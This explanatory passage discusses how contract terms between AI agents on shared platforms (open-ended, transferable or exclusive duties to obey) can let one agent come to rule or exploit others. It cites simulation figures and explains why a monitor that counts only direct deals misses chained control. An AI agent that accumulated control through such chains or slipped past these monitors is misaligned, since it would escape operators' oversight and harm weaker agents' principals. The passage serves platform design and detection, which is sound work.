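*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies running platforms for AI agents could change any rules that lead dominant agents to exploit weaker ones. The pairwise models help identify which rules might do this. The table compares two forms of a deal in which Ann's agent agrees to take instructions from Carl's.

| Term | Less risk of a single ruler | More risk of a single ruler |
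|---|---|---|
| Duration | The duty ends after one delivery. | The duty continues until Carl's agent ends it. |
| Transferability | The duty ends if Carl's agent submits to another agent. | The duty passes to the new superior. |
| Exclusivity | Ann's agent can make similar deals with others. | Ann's agent can deal only through Carl's. |
| Exit | Ann's agent can leave after giving notice. | Ann's agent needs permission to leave. |

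The transfer of followers from one agent to another probably deserves the most attention. Without it, nine agents that tossed coins needed an average of 255 concessions to come under one ruler, instead of eight. A designer could require each follower's consent to a transfer, which would also make the arrangement more like Hobbes's authorization.

An expiry date prevents a single ruler more reliably than it prevents concentration of control. In the merge-and-leave model, a thousand agents that rarely left almost never had a single ruler, but 99 percent of them were still under a leader. A designer worried about exploitation should therefore track how many agents each leader controls, even if no leader controls them all.

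Exclusive deals make a dominant agent harder to resist, though a single ruler can emerge without them. If Dora's agent may cooperate only with Ann's, it can't join a coalition against Ann. It also has no other partner ready if it leaves, so a formal right of exit may be of little use. A long notice period would weaken that right further, as a long lock-in did in the model by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues.

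These terms can also be useful. A supplier may need a long commitment before it builds something for one customer, and a business may reasonably want its contracts to survive a change of owner. The greatest danger comes from an open-ended duty to obey that also passes to each new superior. By contrast, a single payment under threat may be unjust, but it doesn't give the winner control over what the loser does next.

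To detect a ruler, a platform would have to trace duties to obey through several agents. Suppose Ann's agent answers to Ben's, Ben's to Carl's, and Carl's to Dora's, and each duty is transferable. Dora's agent has made only one deal, but it controls the other three agents. A monitor that counts only each agent's own deals could not distinguish Dora's agent from one with a single subordinate.
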